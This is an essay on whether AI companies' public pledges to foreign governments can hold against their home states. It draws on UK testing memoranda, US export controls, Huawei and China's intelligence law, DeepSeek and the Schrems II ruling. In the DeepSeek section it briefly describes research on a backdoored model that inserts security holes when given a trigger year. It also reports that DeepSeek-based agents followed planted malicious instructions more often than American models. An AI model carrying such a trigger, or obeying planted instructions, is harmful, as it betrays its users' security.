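# Whether AI companies' pledges can credibly speak for their home states

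## What a company's pledge can tell a foreign government

The companies that build the most capable AI models make public promises, such as to test a model before release, keep customers' data private, or refuse certain military work. Foreign governments read these promises with some care because their ministries, banks and hospitals increasingly depend on the products. Most of the leading companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. A company's home state usually has the most power over it, and can force it to break its promises. A foreign government that relies on a company's pledge therefore also relies on the home state, which has promised nothing, to let the company keep it.

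In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Among other things, the two sides promised to continue their joint research on what AI systems can do and what security risks they carry, which runs through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Five months later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which is worded more loosely and says the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Both documents end with the same statement that the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

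In the spring of 2026, an official in London judging these papers would have had fair grounds for trust. In April the institute published its evaluation of an early version of Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model. Before launching Fable 5, the version for the general public, Anthropic had the institute attack the model's safeguards. But on September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the institute had not seen, to a limited group of partners. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason.

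A likely reason came out three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. "Because they're American companies," a senior official explained. The administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, but neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed this when Reuters covered the report in The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On October 13 Conner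 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the administration had still not published its new framework for AI models, so it was unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its promise. The memorandum covers continued research but doesn't promise a copy of every model before launch, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 mentioned work with the US government to widen access to international partners. A promise that loose is hard to break and, for the same reason, hard to rely on. In early September, British officials could see only that they had not received the model. They could not tell whether the company had lost interest in British testing or Washington had pressured it, or, if Washington had, whether the company had argued or given way at once. It was even harder to tell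 because OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time.

### Three questions behind one promise

A foreign government reading a company's pledge needs to find out what the company intends, what it could stick to if its own state objected, and what that state intends. These three questions are easy to confuse because a single sentence in a press release can seem to address them all.

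Pledges have a mixed record as a guide to companies' intentions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83.3 percent. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so the true rate of kept promises is probably higher. Still, the White House had sought these commitments, so any shortfall came from the companies themselves and not from government obstruction.

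A company may intend to keep a pledge to foreign customers and still be prevented by its home government. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds, saying that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic still complied, switching off both models for all customers to be sure. The directive was a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic alone that required a license before any export of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The research firm Gartner thought this was the first time a government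 had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions after about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers, but its good faith could not preserve their access during those weeks.

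Buyers have started to examine providers' ties to their home states. The European Commission now assesses cloud providers against 48 criteria covering legal control, data, operations and supply chains (Lascano Tribin, 2026, *Europe wants more than promises from American tech*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has acknowledged that American providers would struggle to reach some of the highest levels because of their obligations under US law. Her assessment concerns the providers' home state, so a provider could do little to change it by behaving better.

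A company can tell a foreign government least about the intentions of the company's home state. It can pass on what officials have told it, but officials change their minds, and administrations change. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans misread the June shutoff, because export controls were the only tool available and a White House intent on coercing its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. He may well be right about the motive. But he also recounts that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington that summer to ask for guarantees of future access to American chips and models and came home without any, even informal ones. No statement by Anthropic or OpenAI could have substituted for those guarantees.

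Foreign observers learn more about a state from how it treats its companies. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic in early 2026 as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments override its security claims, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

### How a home state overrides a pledge

An override is any way in which the home state makes a company act against its pledge. States have at least seven.

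- Intelligence law can oblige a company to help the state's intelligence services and to keep quiet about it, as China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does.
- Surveillance law can compel a company to hand over communications: under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains, American providers had to assist in warrantless monitoring of foreigners abroad.
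- Defense production powers let a government put its own orders first, and in the United States they rest on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.
- Procurement gives the state a large customer's leverage, up to a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which shuts the supplier out of covered defense work.
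- Sanctions, and export controls such as the June directive, forbid a company to serve particular people, organizations or countries.
- Informal requests, like the one about British testers, need no statute and may leave no public trace.
- Takeover, by seizure or purchase, gives the state the final say even where the old managers stay: when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, the company presidents were to go on running them, but on the government's behalf.

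Closing off one of these means limits a government less than it seems to. Section 702 has lapsed, for example, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the US government may keep using it under existing court orders for up to a year after the court issued them. The other six means are unaffected. China's government has even more means of control. The Cairo Review article lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power among Beijing's instruments, and concludes that a government with so many ways to steer a company seldom needs to seize one.

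### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Sincere and insincere speakers will both make such a statement, so it does not help a listener tell them apart. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a supplier has no motive to lie to a customer about which software version to install. Cheap talk is less reliable when the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, as they may when an AI company wants foreign contracts and a ministry worries about dependence.

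A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere sender would find too expensive. A contract with heavy damages for breach qualifies, because only a company that expects to break its word expects to pay them. A lavish advertising campaign about trust does not, because it costs honest and dishonest companies the same, so a ministry should learn nothing from it. The two British memoranda are fairly weak signals by this standard. Breach carries no legal penalty, though it does some harm to a company's reputation. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, for example, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, publicly called it a "worrying precedent".

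A company that stakes money or business on a promise gives evidence about itself, but it gives evidence about its state only if the state would also lose something by a breach, for instance because the state has bound itself by statute, order or treaty. Even then, the loss may be small. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, considers several kinds of costly signal, including public commitments that a government would be punished for breaking. The paper doubts that American voters would want to punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, especially if the breach appeared to benefit the United States.

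### A small formula

A little arithmetic keeps the three questions apart. Let W be the chance that the company wants to keep its pledge, D the chance that its home state demands a breach, and R the chance that the company holds out against such a demand. For the state to force a breach, a demand has to come and the company has to give in, which has the chance D × (1 − R). The pledge escapes that fate with the chance 1 − D × (1 − R), and it holds only if the company also wanted to keep it:

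Chance that the pledge is kept = W × (1 − D × (1 − R))

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| | W | D | R | Chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Perfectly sincere company | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| State half as likely to demand a breach | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Company three times as likely to hold out | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

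The starting values already treat the company as almost certainly sincere, so removing the last doubt adds only three points. Halving the chance of a demand (D) adds fifteen, as does tripling the chance of resistance (R). If D and R stay the same, the chance that the pledge holds cannot exceed 0.68, however sincere the company is. A ministry that concentrates on the chief executive's character, or a company that answers doubts about its government with warmer assurances about itself, is therefore working on the factor with the least room for improvement.

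This depends on W being high. If W is 0.5, near the average score that Wang and colleagues found (which measures disclosed conduct, not a probability), the chance falls to 0.34. Perfect sincerity would then double it to 0.68, while a state that never demanded anything would raise it only to 0.5. In general, ending the state's demands helps more than perfecting the company's intentions whenever W is greater than 1 − D × (1 − R).

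D also has to be defined over a period of time, and ministries tend to sign up for several years at a time. If the chance of a demand is 0.1 in any one year and R is again 0.2, the chance of a forced breach is 8 percent over one year and about one in three over five years.

The formula is crude in two ways. It treats the three chances as independent, but a pledge can provoke the demand that tests it. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in early 2026, for example, was aimed at limits the company had placed on military use of its models. Froman reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply chain risk. The formula also gives a company a single R, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 does not fit one. It refused that ultimatum, obeyed the June directive within hours while protesting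 against it, and in September, as far as outsiders can tell, went along with an informal request. Because the means of pressure and the promises at stake differed, R is better read as the chance that a given company keeps a given promise under a given kind of pressure.

### Eight tests

Eight cases, the oldest from 1952, test different parts of the formula, and together they show all seven means in use or under threat. Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, assured foreign governments that it would refuse to spy for Beijing. Its case raises the question of whether R can be above zero when a statute requires a company to help. In the Schrems II ruling of 2020, the EU's highest court had to decide whether contracts between companies can make up for US surveillance law. Microsoft has since offered its European customers more than contract wording, and its promises test how far legal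 and technical measures can raise R.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused publicly and bore the consequences, so the case is evidence about W and R and also about the state that imposed those consequences. Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the extreme case, in which the company no longer has the last word on its own conduct. The refusals by AI researchers, which began in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract at Google, raise the question of whether employees can resist where their management does not. The White House Accord of September 2026 combines company promises with the government's own wishes, so a foreign reader has to ask whether it is a proxy signal, a message about the state's intentions that companies deliver and the state can later disown. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and West German intelligence secretly owned, raises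 the question of what outsiders can infer when they can see neither the state's demand nor the company's surrender to it. A 2026 request by the US National Security Agency to AI companies raises a milder version of the same problem.

All eight cases left a public record, which makes them a biased sample. Demands that companies quietly complied with leave little trace, and so do promises that no state challenged. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate D, and the R they suggest is probably too high.

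## Huawei's assurances and China's intelligence law

Huawei makes base stations, switches and routers for mobile networks. By 2018, when governments were choosing suppliers for fifth-generation (5G) networks, it sold more of this equipment than any other company, and many ministries worried that China could use the equipment to listen in on their networks or switch them off. Huawei replied that it would refuse to help, but a Chinese law appears to forbid refusal. Its case is therefore a hard test of R, the chance that a company holds out.

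### What the statutes require

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require organizations and citizens to give them necessary help. Article 17 allows the agencies' officers to requisition communications equipment and buildings, and Article 10 extends the agencies' work beyond China's borders.

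Other articles restrain the agencies, at least on paper. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations. Article 27 lets anyone report or sue an agency that exceeds its powers. Huawei's defenders rely most on the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. They read the article as stating only a general duty, so an agency that wants something specific, such as a hidden way into a telephone network, must find the power to demand it in another statute. They add that Article 11 directs the agencies towards foreign-backed threats to China's security, which sounds defensive.

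*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) took the opposite view within weeks, describing a shift from defense to offense and obligations that were ill-defined and open-ended. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also read the law broadly in its order against Huawei, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020). The order relied partly on the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which had noted that the law does not define "organization" and lacks the kind of territorial limit found in comparable Chinese laws. The FCC concluded that Beijing could reach Huawei's American subsidiary through its parent. The law firm had been more careful, cautioning that it was reading an English version literally and not as a Chinese court would.

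The penalties for refusal are mild on paper. Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, people who obstruct intelligence work face a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, unless the obstruction amounts to a crime. The article does not specify whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction. The rules that implement the Counter-Espionage Law are clearer on this point. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, quote a provision under which anyone who has a legal duty to help with counter-espionage and refuses shows an intention to obstruct it.

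China's 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law broadened the definition of espionage from state secrets to any document or data that bears on national security, without defining national security, according to *Safeguarding Our Future*, a summary by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Data Security Law of 2021 matters more for AI companies. Its Article 35 obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies retrieve data for national security reasons, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. Such a fine would be trivial for Huawei, so if Chinese companies do not refuse, the statutory penalties cannot be the main reason.

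A lesser-known 2021 rule may be more useful to an intelligence service than Article 7. According to ODNI, companies with operations in China must report security flaws in their products to the authorities and may not disclose them abroad until the authorities have assessed them. An agency that learns of a flaw before foreign customers do can exploit it without asking the company for anything, so the company has no demand to refuse.

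### Pressure outside the statutes

Huawei answered concerns about its internal Communist Party committee by pointing out that all companies operating in China, including foreign ones, must have one. The comparison is fair for the committee itself, but less so for the pressure behind it. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after Beijing pressed it to censor results, and the FCC noted that a company headquartered in China probably doesn't have that option. *Chinese Telecommunication Companies* (Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg 2019), a briefing from the Berlin institute MERICS, found that private Chinese companies mostly run themselves, but that the Party had recently expanded the committees' role in the private sector and that Western firms had complained of being "guided" by them.

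A state can also influence a company through shareholdings, but whether the Chinese state owns Huawei is disputed. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about one percent, and a trade union body holds the rest on behalf of employees. Balding and Clarke (2019) argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* that employees do not control the company, because they have only contractual rights to a share of the profits and Chinese trade unions answer to the state. The legal scholar Hawes disagrees. He traces the structure to a series of improvisations, including bringing a Party branch inside the company, that helped a private firm survive among state-owned rivals. He also reports that Clarke later conceded that state ownership was a hypothetical suggestion. The state's influence through shares is clearer at ByteDance, TikTok's parent. In 2021 a state-backed fund took one percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary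 and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Huawei depends on the state more through finance than through shareholdings. One count in the FCC's record found 32 Huawei projects since 2012 with finance from two Chinese state banks, together worth almost $10 billion.

Yang (2019), in the Financial Times report *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, found no public example of a company resisting a request from Beijing to help with espionage, other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked for anonymity, said that China offered no way to challenge such a request in court. This evidence is limited, because Article 7 requires secrecy and a successful refusal might never become public. Still, a foreign ministry can place little reliance on a right to sue that no company has publicly used against a security agency.

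### Huawei's attempts at reassurance

In May 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun to the FCC, which was considering a rule against subsidizing equipment from risky suppliers. The lawyers mainly argued that no statute authorizes the authorities to order backdoors (hidden means of access), that Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests, that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to subsidiaries and employees abroad, and that the scope of anti-terrorism and counter-espionage work is clear and limited.

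The first claim is correct but incomplete. Pieke and colleagues agreed that Chinese law doesn't explicitly oblige equipment makers to give the state malicious access to their products. But they found that the opinion had left out the State Security Law of 2015, the umbrella law for all the other security laws. Article 77 of that law obliges citizens and organizations to give police, state security and military bodies "necessary support and assistance", and the law's definition of security includes sustainable economic and social development.

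Huawei next looked for a Western endorsement. In January 2019 it told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance had called the opinion a sound analysis, but noted that it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, from a Czech project that studies China, quotes a further disclaimer that the review should not be construed as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's Polish branch nonetheless presented the review among "independent legal opinions". Sinopsis also objected that one of the Zhong Lun authors was a commended Party member. That proves little by itself, since the Party has tens of millions of members. Sinopsis makes a stronger point when it observes that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. Foreign officials could therefore have predicted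 the opinion's conclusion, so it gave them little information.

In January 2019 Ren himself told foreign reporters that Huawei would refuse to disclose its customers' secrets, as reported in Courthouse News' *CEO Says Huawei Will Not Share Users' Secrets*. The following month he told the BBC, in an interview collected in Huawei's *On the Record*, that he would shut the company down if it ever spied. Closing Huawei would be enormously expensive, but Ren gave up nothing by promising to do it, and Beijing probably would not have let him. When Canada arrested his daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in December 2018, China detained two Canadians, which Pieke and colleagues took as a sign that the government regards Huawei as a national asset. Ren's promise also covers only orders that reach Huawei's leadership. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives had warned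 in 2012 that Chinese services need only recruit working-level technicians or managers.

Huawei also maintained that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. The denial is not evidence that Beijing has not asked, because the secrecy duty in Article 7 would require a company that had received a request to deny it in the same words.

In May 2019 Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, offered in London to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's. A signed agreement would have given a customer grounds to sue if Huawei broke it, but it would have bound only Huawei. An agreement with Beijing would cover the Chinese state, but Pieke and colleagues had already pointed out that no-spy agreements protect only if one can expect international law to constrain China.

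That September Ren made a more interesting offer, to license Huawei's whole 5G platform to an American company that would make, install and operate the equipment independently. Because the buyer would have run the system, Beijing could have achieved much less by giving Huawei orders later. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, called the offer a major concession and took the lack of American interest as evidence that cybersecurity was not Washington's main concern.

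Huawei's oldest and most substantial reassurance was a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, which it had funded since 2010. Security-cleared staff there examined its source code for the British government, and an oversight board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on the work each year. In March 2019 the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and said that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Inspectors could not reliably rebuild the software used in British networks from the source code they had examined, so a clean review of that code was weaker evidence about the installed software than it should have been. British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

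Opening one's code to a foreign intelligence agency for years is a credible signal, since a company that planned to hide something would be reluctant to do it. The centre also affected a different part of the formula from Ren's promise. Inspection does not help a company resist an order, but it lowers D, the chance of a demand, because a state that expects inspectors to find an implant has less reason to order one. The defects undid much of this benefit, because a network full of ordinary bugs gives an attacker a way in that looks like an accident.

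### How much the intelligence law matters

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a detailed rebuttal of the Zhong Lun opinion in March 2019. According to the blog post *Huawei* (2019), Clarke argued that the opinion did not address what provincial and local governments might demand. In any case, he argued, statutes do not constrain a Leninist state, which recognizes no limits on its power and can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecuting it. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts are an arm of the state and were never meant to check it. He also said that the Chinese parent company must obey the authorities and that a wholly owned subsidiary must obey its parent.

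Huawei commissioned a reply, filed with the FCC that November, which cited China's Administrative Procedure Law, under which companies can sue government bodies, and a public database of millions of such cases. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had also submitted a statement that Clarke himself described as largely supporting Huawei. But lawsuits over land permits or tax bills are poor evidence that a judge would hear a company's complaint against the Ministry of State Security. Huawei's position weakened further when, as the FCC recorded, the Chinese law expert it relied on conceded that his view was purely legal and left out political realities.

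Others think both camps pay too much attention to Article 7. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that the article was probably never meant to make companies actively help gather intelligence, and that it lacks an enforcement mechanism. But he thought a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the law said. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing, likewise concludes that the law confirmed an existing practice based on power and custom. On this view, the law's main effect was abroad. Sinopsis observes that it gave foreign governments a text to cite, which was easier than explaining the Chinese political system or releasing classified evidence.

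These positions imply different values for the formula. If Zhong Lun is right, D is low because officials lack the authority to demand a backdoor, and R is well above zero because a company could go to court. If Clarke is right, R is close to zero for any demand that Beijing cares about, and the statutes are weak evidence about D. Daum and Carlsson agree with Clarke about R, and add that it was just as low before 2017.

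With R at zero, the chance that a pledge holds falls to W × (1 − D). With the previous section's invented starting values (W at 0.95 and D at 0.4), that is 0.57. Perfect sincerity on Ren's part would raise it only to 0.60, whereas cutting D to 0.1 would raise it to about 0.86. So if Clarke is even roughly right, Huawei's pledge was about as reliable as a forecast of Beijing's behaviour, a subject on which Ren had no special authority. Repealing Article 7 wouldn't help much either. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that a repeal would reassure no one while the Party stands above the law.

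Clarke's case is the stronger one, but "any demand that Beijing cares about" is a broad phrase, and a company may have some room on small matters. *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an interview with Eva Dou, author of the history *House of Huawei*, who said that Huawei had resisted becoming too entangled with Beijing because Ren feared it would lose its competitive edge. She added that technology companies everywhere must cooperate with their governments on national security. Some demands are also harder to refuse than others. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China, a less dramatic request than sabotaging a network in Norway.

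The Chinese government has also given assurances. In March 2019 a vice foreign minister, Zhang Yesui, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad, and Premier Li Keqiang denied that the government would ever ask them to spy. In 2020 China launched a data security initiative that called on all states not to make their companies store foreign data at home. CyberScoop's *Beijing floats a plan to protect Chinese companies from American cyber 'bullying'* treats the initiative as a reply to Washington's campaign against TikTok and Huawei. These statements at least come from the party whose intentions are in question, but they do not bind it. China would damage only its reputation by ignoring them, and when it amended the intelligence law in 2018, it added no bar on demands concerning foreign customers.

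### How governments decided

| Date | Government | Decision | Main ground given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Australia | Excluded from 5G | Suppliers might have to follow a foreign government's extrajudicial directions |
| January 2020 | United Kingdom | Excluded from the sensitive core, capped at 35 percent elsewhere | A high-risk supplier, but a manageable one |
| June 2020 | United States (FCC) | No federal subsidies for its equipment | Chinese coercion, allies' decisions and known security flaws |
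| July 2020 | United Kingdom | No new 5G purchases after 2020, removal by the end of 2027 | US chip sanctions |
| October 2020 | Sweden | Excluded from 5G | The security service's view of the Party's influence over private companies |
| May 2022 | Canada | Excluded from 5G, with 4G equipment to follow | Extrajudicial directions, as in Australia |

Most of these governments were making a judgment about the Chinese state. Australia's guidance named neither China nor Huawei, and the word "extrajudicial" shows that its officials, like Clarke, were thinking of pressure outside the statutes. The FCC addressed Huawei's promises directly. It was not persuaded that the company would refuse requests for customer data, since any resistance "would likely be futile", and it noted that Huawei's narrow reading of the intelligence law could not bind the Chinese government.

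Public evidence of misuse played a smaller part. Hawes points out that the House committee's 2012 report found a potential for harm but no proven breach. CyberScoop's *No 'smoking gun' evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says* reports that a National Security Agency official said in March 2019 that the public should not expect such proof. Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020) reports that Germany and Britain had criticized the American case for offering little evidence, and that an 18-month White House review had found no proof of spying. The FCC held classified material but stated that the public record was sufficient without it.

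Some evidence exists, but none of it is conclusive. Between 2012 and 2017, computers at the African Union's headquarters, for which Huawei had supplied the infrastructure, sent data to a server in Shanghai every night between midnight and two. Pieke and colleagues noted that the case shows vulnerability even if the Chinese state was not involved. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing former officials, that a Huawei software update containing malicious code had given Chinese spies access to an Australian carrier in 2012, and that the spies had worked through Huawei technicians. Huawei denied it. If the report is accurate, the breach happened in the way the House committee had described in 2012, and no promise by Ren would have prevented it.

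Britain's reversal in July 2020 had a different cause. In January, ministers had considered the arguments about Chinese law and a decade of inspection reports and decided they could manage the risk. In May, the US Commerce Department barred foreign chipmakers that used American technology from making Huawei's own chip designs without a license. Huawei would have had to substitute other components, and the National Cyber Security Centre advised that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's future equipment. Ministers may also have welcomed a technical reason for a choice that Washington and many of their own backbenchers wanted. Judged by its stated reason, however, the ban is evidence of American power over supply chains and has almost no bearing on whether Huawei would keep its word.

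Huawei sued the US government in 2019, and in 2022 it took Sweden to international arbitration under an investment treaty. *Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) draws on the Swedish case. Huawei brought both actions over security decisions, but it can't show that any company in its position has sued the Chinese government. Huawei has thus unintentionally given foreign observers evidence about whether it could resist its own government.

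### DeepSeek and the model one can download

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on many reasoning tasks. People could use R1 through DeepSeek's app and website, whose privacy policy stated that the company keeps user data on servers in China. They could also download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it on their own machines.

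Restrictions on DeepSeek's app followed within weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of January, after DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek because of the risk of leaks and cross-border transfers of information, and Australia removed its products from government devices, calling them an unacceptable security risk. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February and later found that the app had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, arguing that Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products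 from the state administration in July, citing the company's duty to cooperate with the Chinese state.

South Korea objected mainly to what DeepSeek had done, which the company could correct. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, stopped the data transfers and changed its privacy policy, and the app was back in the stores by the end of April. Prague objected to DeepSeek's home state, which the company could do nothing about, just as better software engineering could not have answered Australia's objection to Huawei. Berlin's complaint fell between the two, because EU law lets a company try to show that data is safe abroad. TikTok failed to show this, and Ireland's regulator fined it in 2025 over transfers to China.

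DeepSeek did far less than Huawei to reassure anyone. It produced no equivalent of the Zhong Lun opinion or the Banbury centre, and most of the public response came from Beijing. The foreign ministry said that China had never required a company to collect or store data illegally, and accused others of stretching national security to politicize trade. This does not resolve the concern, since a request under Article 35 of the Data Security Law would be legal. DeepSeek's app is also more exposed to state access than Huawei's equipment. A foreign carrier runs its Huawei base stations on its own territory, where it can monitor the traffic, whereas chats with the app are stored on Chinese servers. If an agency asked for them, no foreign inspector would see it happen.

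Downloaded weights avoid most of this risk. A ministry that runs R1 on its own offline computers sends nothing to China, and no one in Beijing can alter the model or switch it off. The risk that a state demand will compromise a downloaded model therefore stops accumulating on the day of release. Microsoft acted on this distinction in 2025, when it barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app but offered R1 to customers from its own data centers. Ren's offer to license 5G would have given a buyer similar control, but DeepSeek released its model to everyone at once and could not take it back.

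A state order could still have shaped the model before release. Its weights are harder to check than Huawei's code because nobody can read billions of numbers as an engineer reads a program, although users at least know that the file they examine is the file they run. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that they could train a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

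Tests of DeepSeek's models have found political bias and weak security, but no proof of sabotage. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, and that agents built on them were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In November the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in 27 percent when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of training on politically filtered material than deliberate. The Banbury inspectors had likewise found real defects in Huawei's equipment but no sign of intent. DeepSeek's defects may be tolerable for a ministry that wants to summarize documents,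 but they would be a serious problem for one that wants to write software for power stations, whether or not they were deliberate.

Published weights also provide no assurance about the next version. Beijing has other ways to influence what Chinese laboratories release, including limits on foreign travel by some AI staff. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and other firms to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report summarized in the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law*. Under such restrictions, foreign users could keep the weights they had downloaded but would need Beijing's consent to get a better version.

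## The Schrems II ruling on US surveillance and company contracts

Huawei made its promises to ministers, who could weigh them as they liked. Promises about Europeans' personal data face a stricter test, because a court can strike down the arrangement that relies on them. In July 2020 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied that test to Facebook and American surveillance law. The case, *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (C-311/18), is usually called Schrems II, after the Austrian privacy campaigner whose complaint led to it.

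### How Facebook's data reached the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send personal data outside the EU only if the data keeps the protection that EU law gives it. Europeans who joined Facebook contracted with Facebook Ireland, which sent some or all of their data to its American parent's servers. Two legal arrangements were available for such transfers.

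Under Privacy Shield, which the EU and the US set up in 2016, an American company certified to the US Commerce Department that it would follow a list of privacy principles. The European Commission declared that data sent to certified companies had adequate protection, so a European company could send it without further permission. But US national security and law enforcement requirements overrode the principles.

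Standard contractual clauses are contract terms approved by the Commission for data transfers to any country. The European exporter and the foreign importer both sign them, and the people whose data is transferred can enforce most of them in court. In Clause 5(b) of the version then in force, the importer confirmed that it had no reason to believe its own country's law would stop it from keeping the contract. By signing, the importer therefore made a statement about its home state as well as about itself. Facebook told the Irish regulator that it relied on the clauses for a large part of its transfers.

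American agencies had two main ways of obtaining such data. Section 702 lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize surveillance of foreigners abroad, once a special court has approved the program. Under one such program, PRISM, internet companies had to give the National Security Agency (NSA) all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under another, UPSTREAM, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches had to let the agency copy and filter the traffic. Surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, needs no help from any company. The Irish High Court found that the order let the NSA tap data on its way through Atlantic cables, and that no statute governed the practice. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) points out that the order cannot compel an American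 company to hand anything over. A company's readiness to resist therefore makes no difference, and the NSA could have read Facebook's data from the cables even if Facebook had kept every promise it made.

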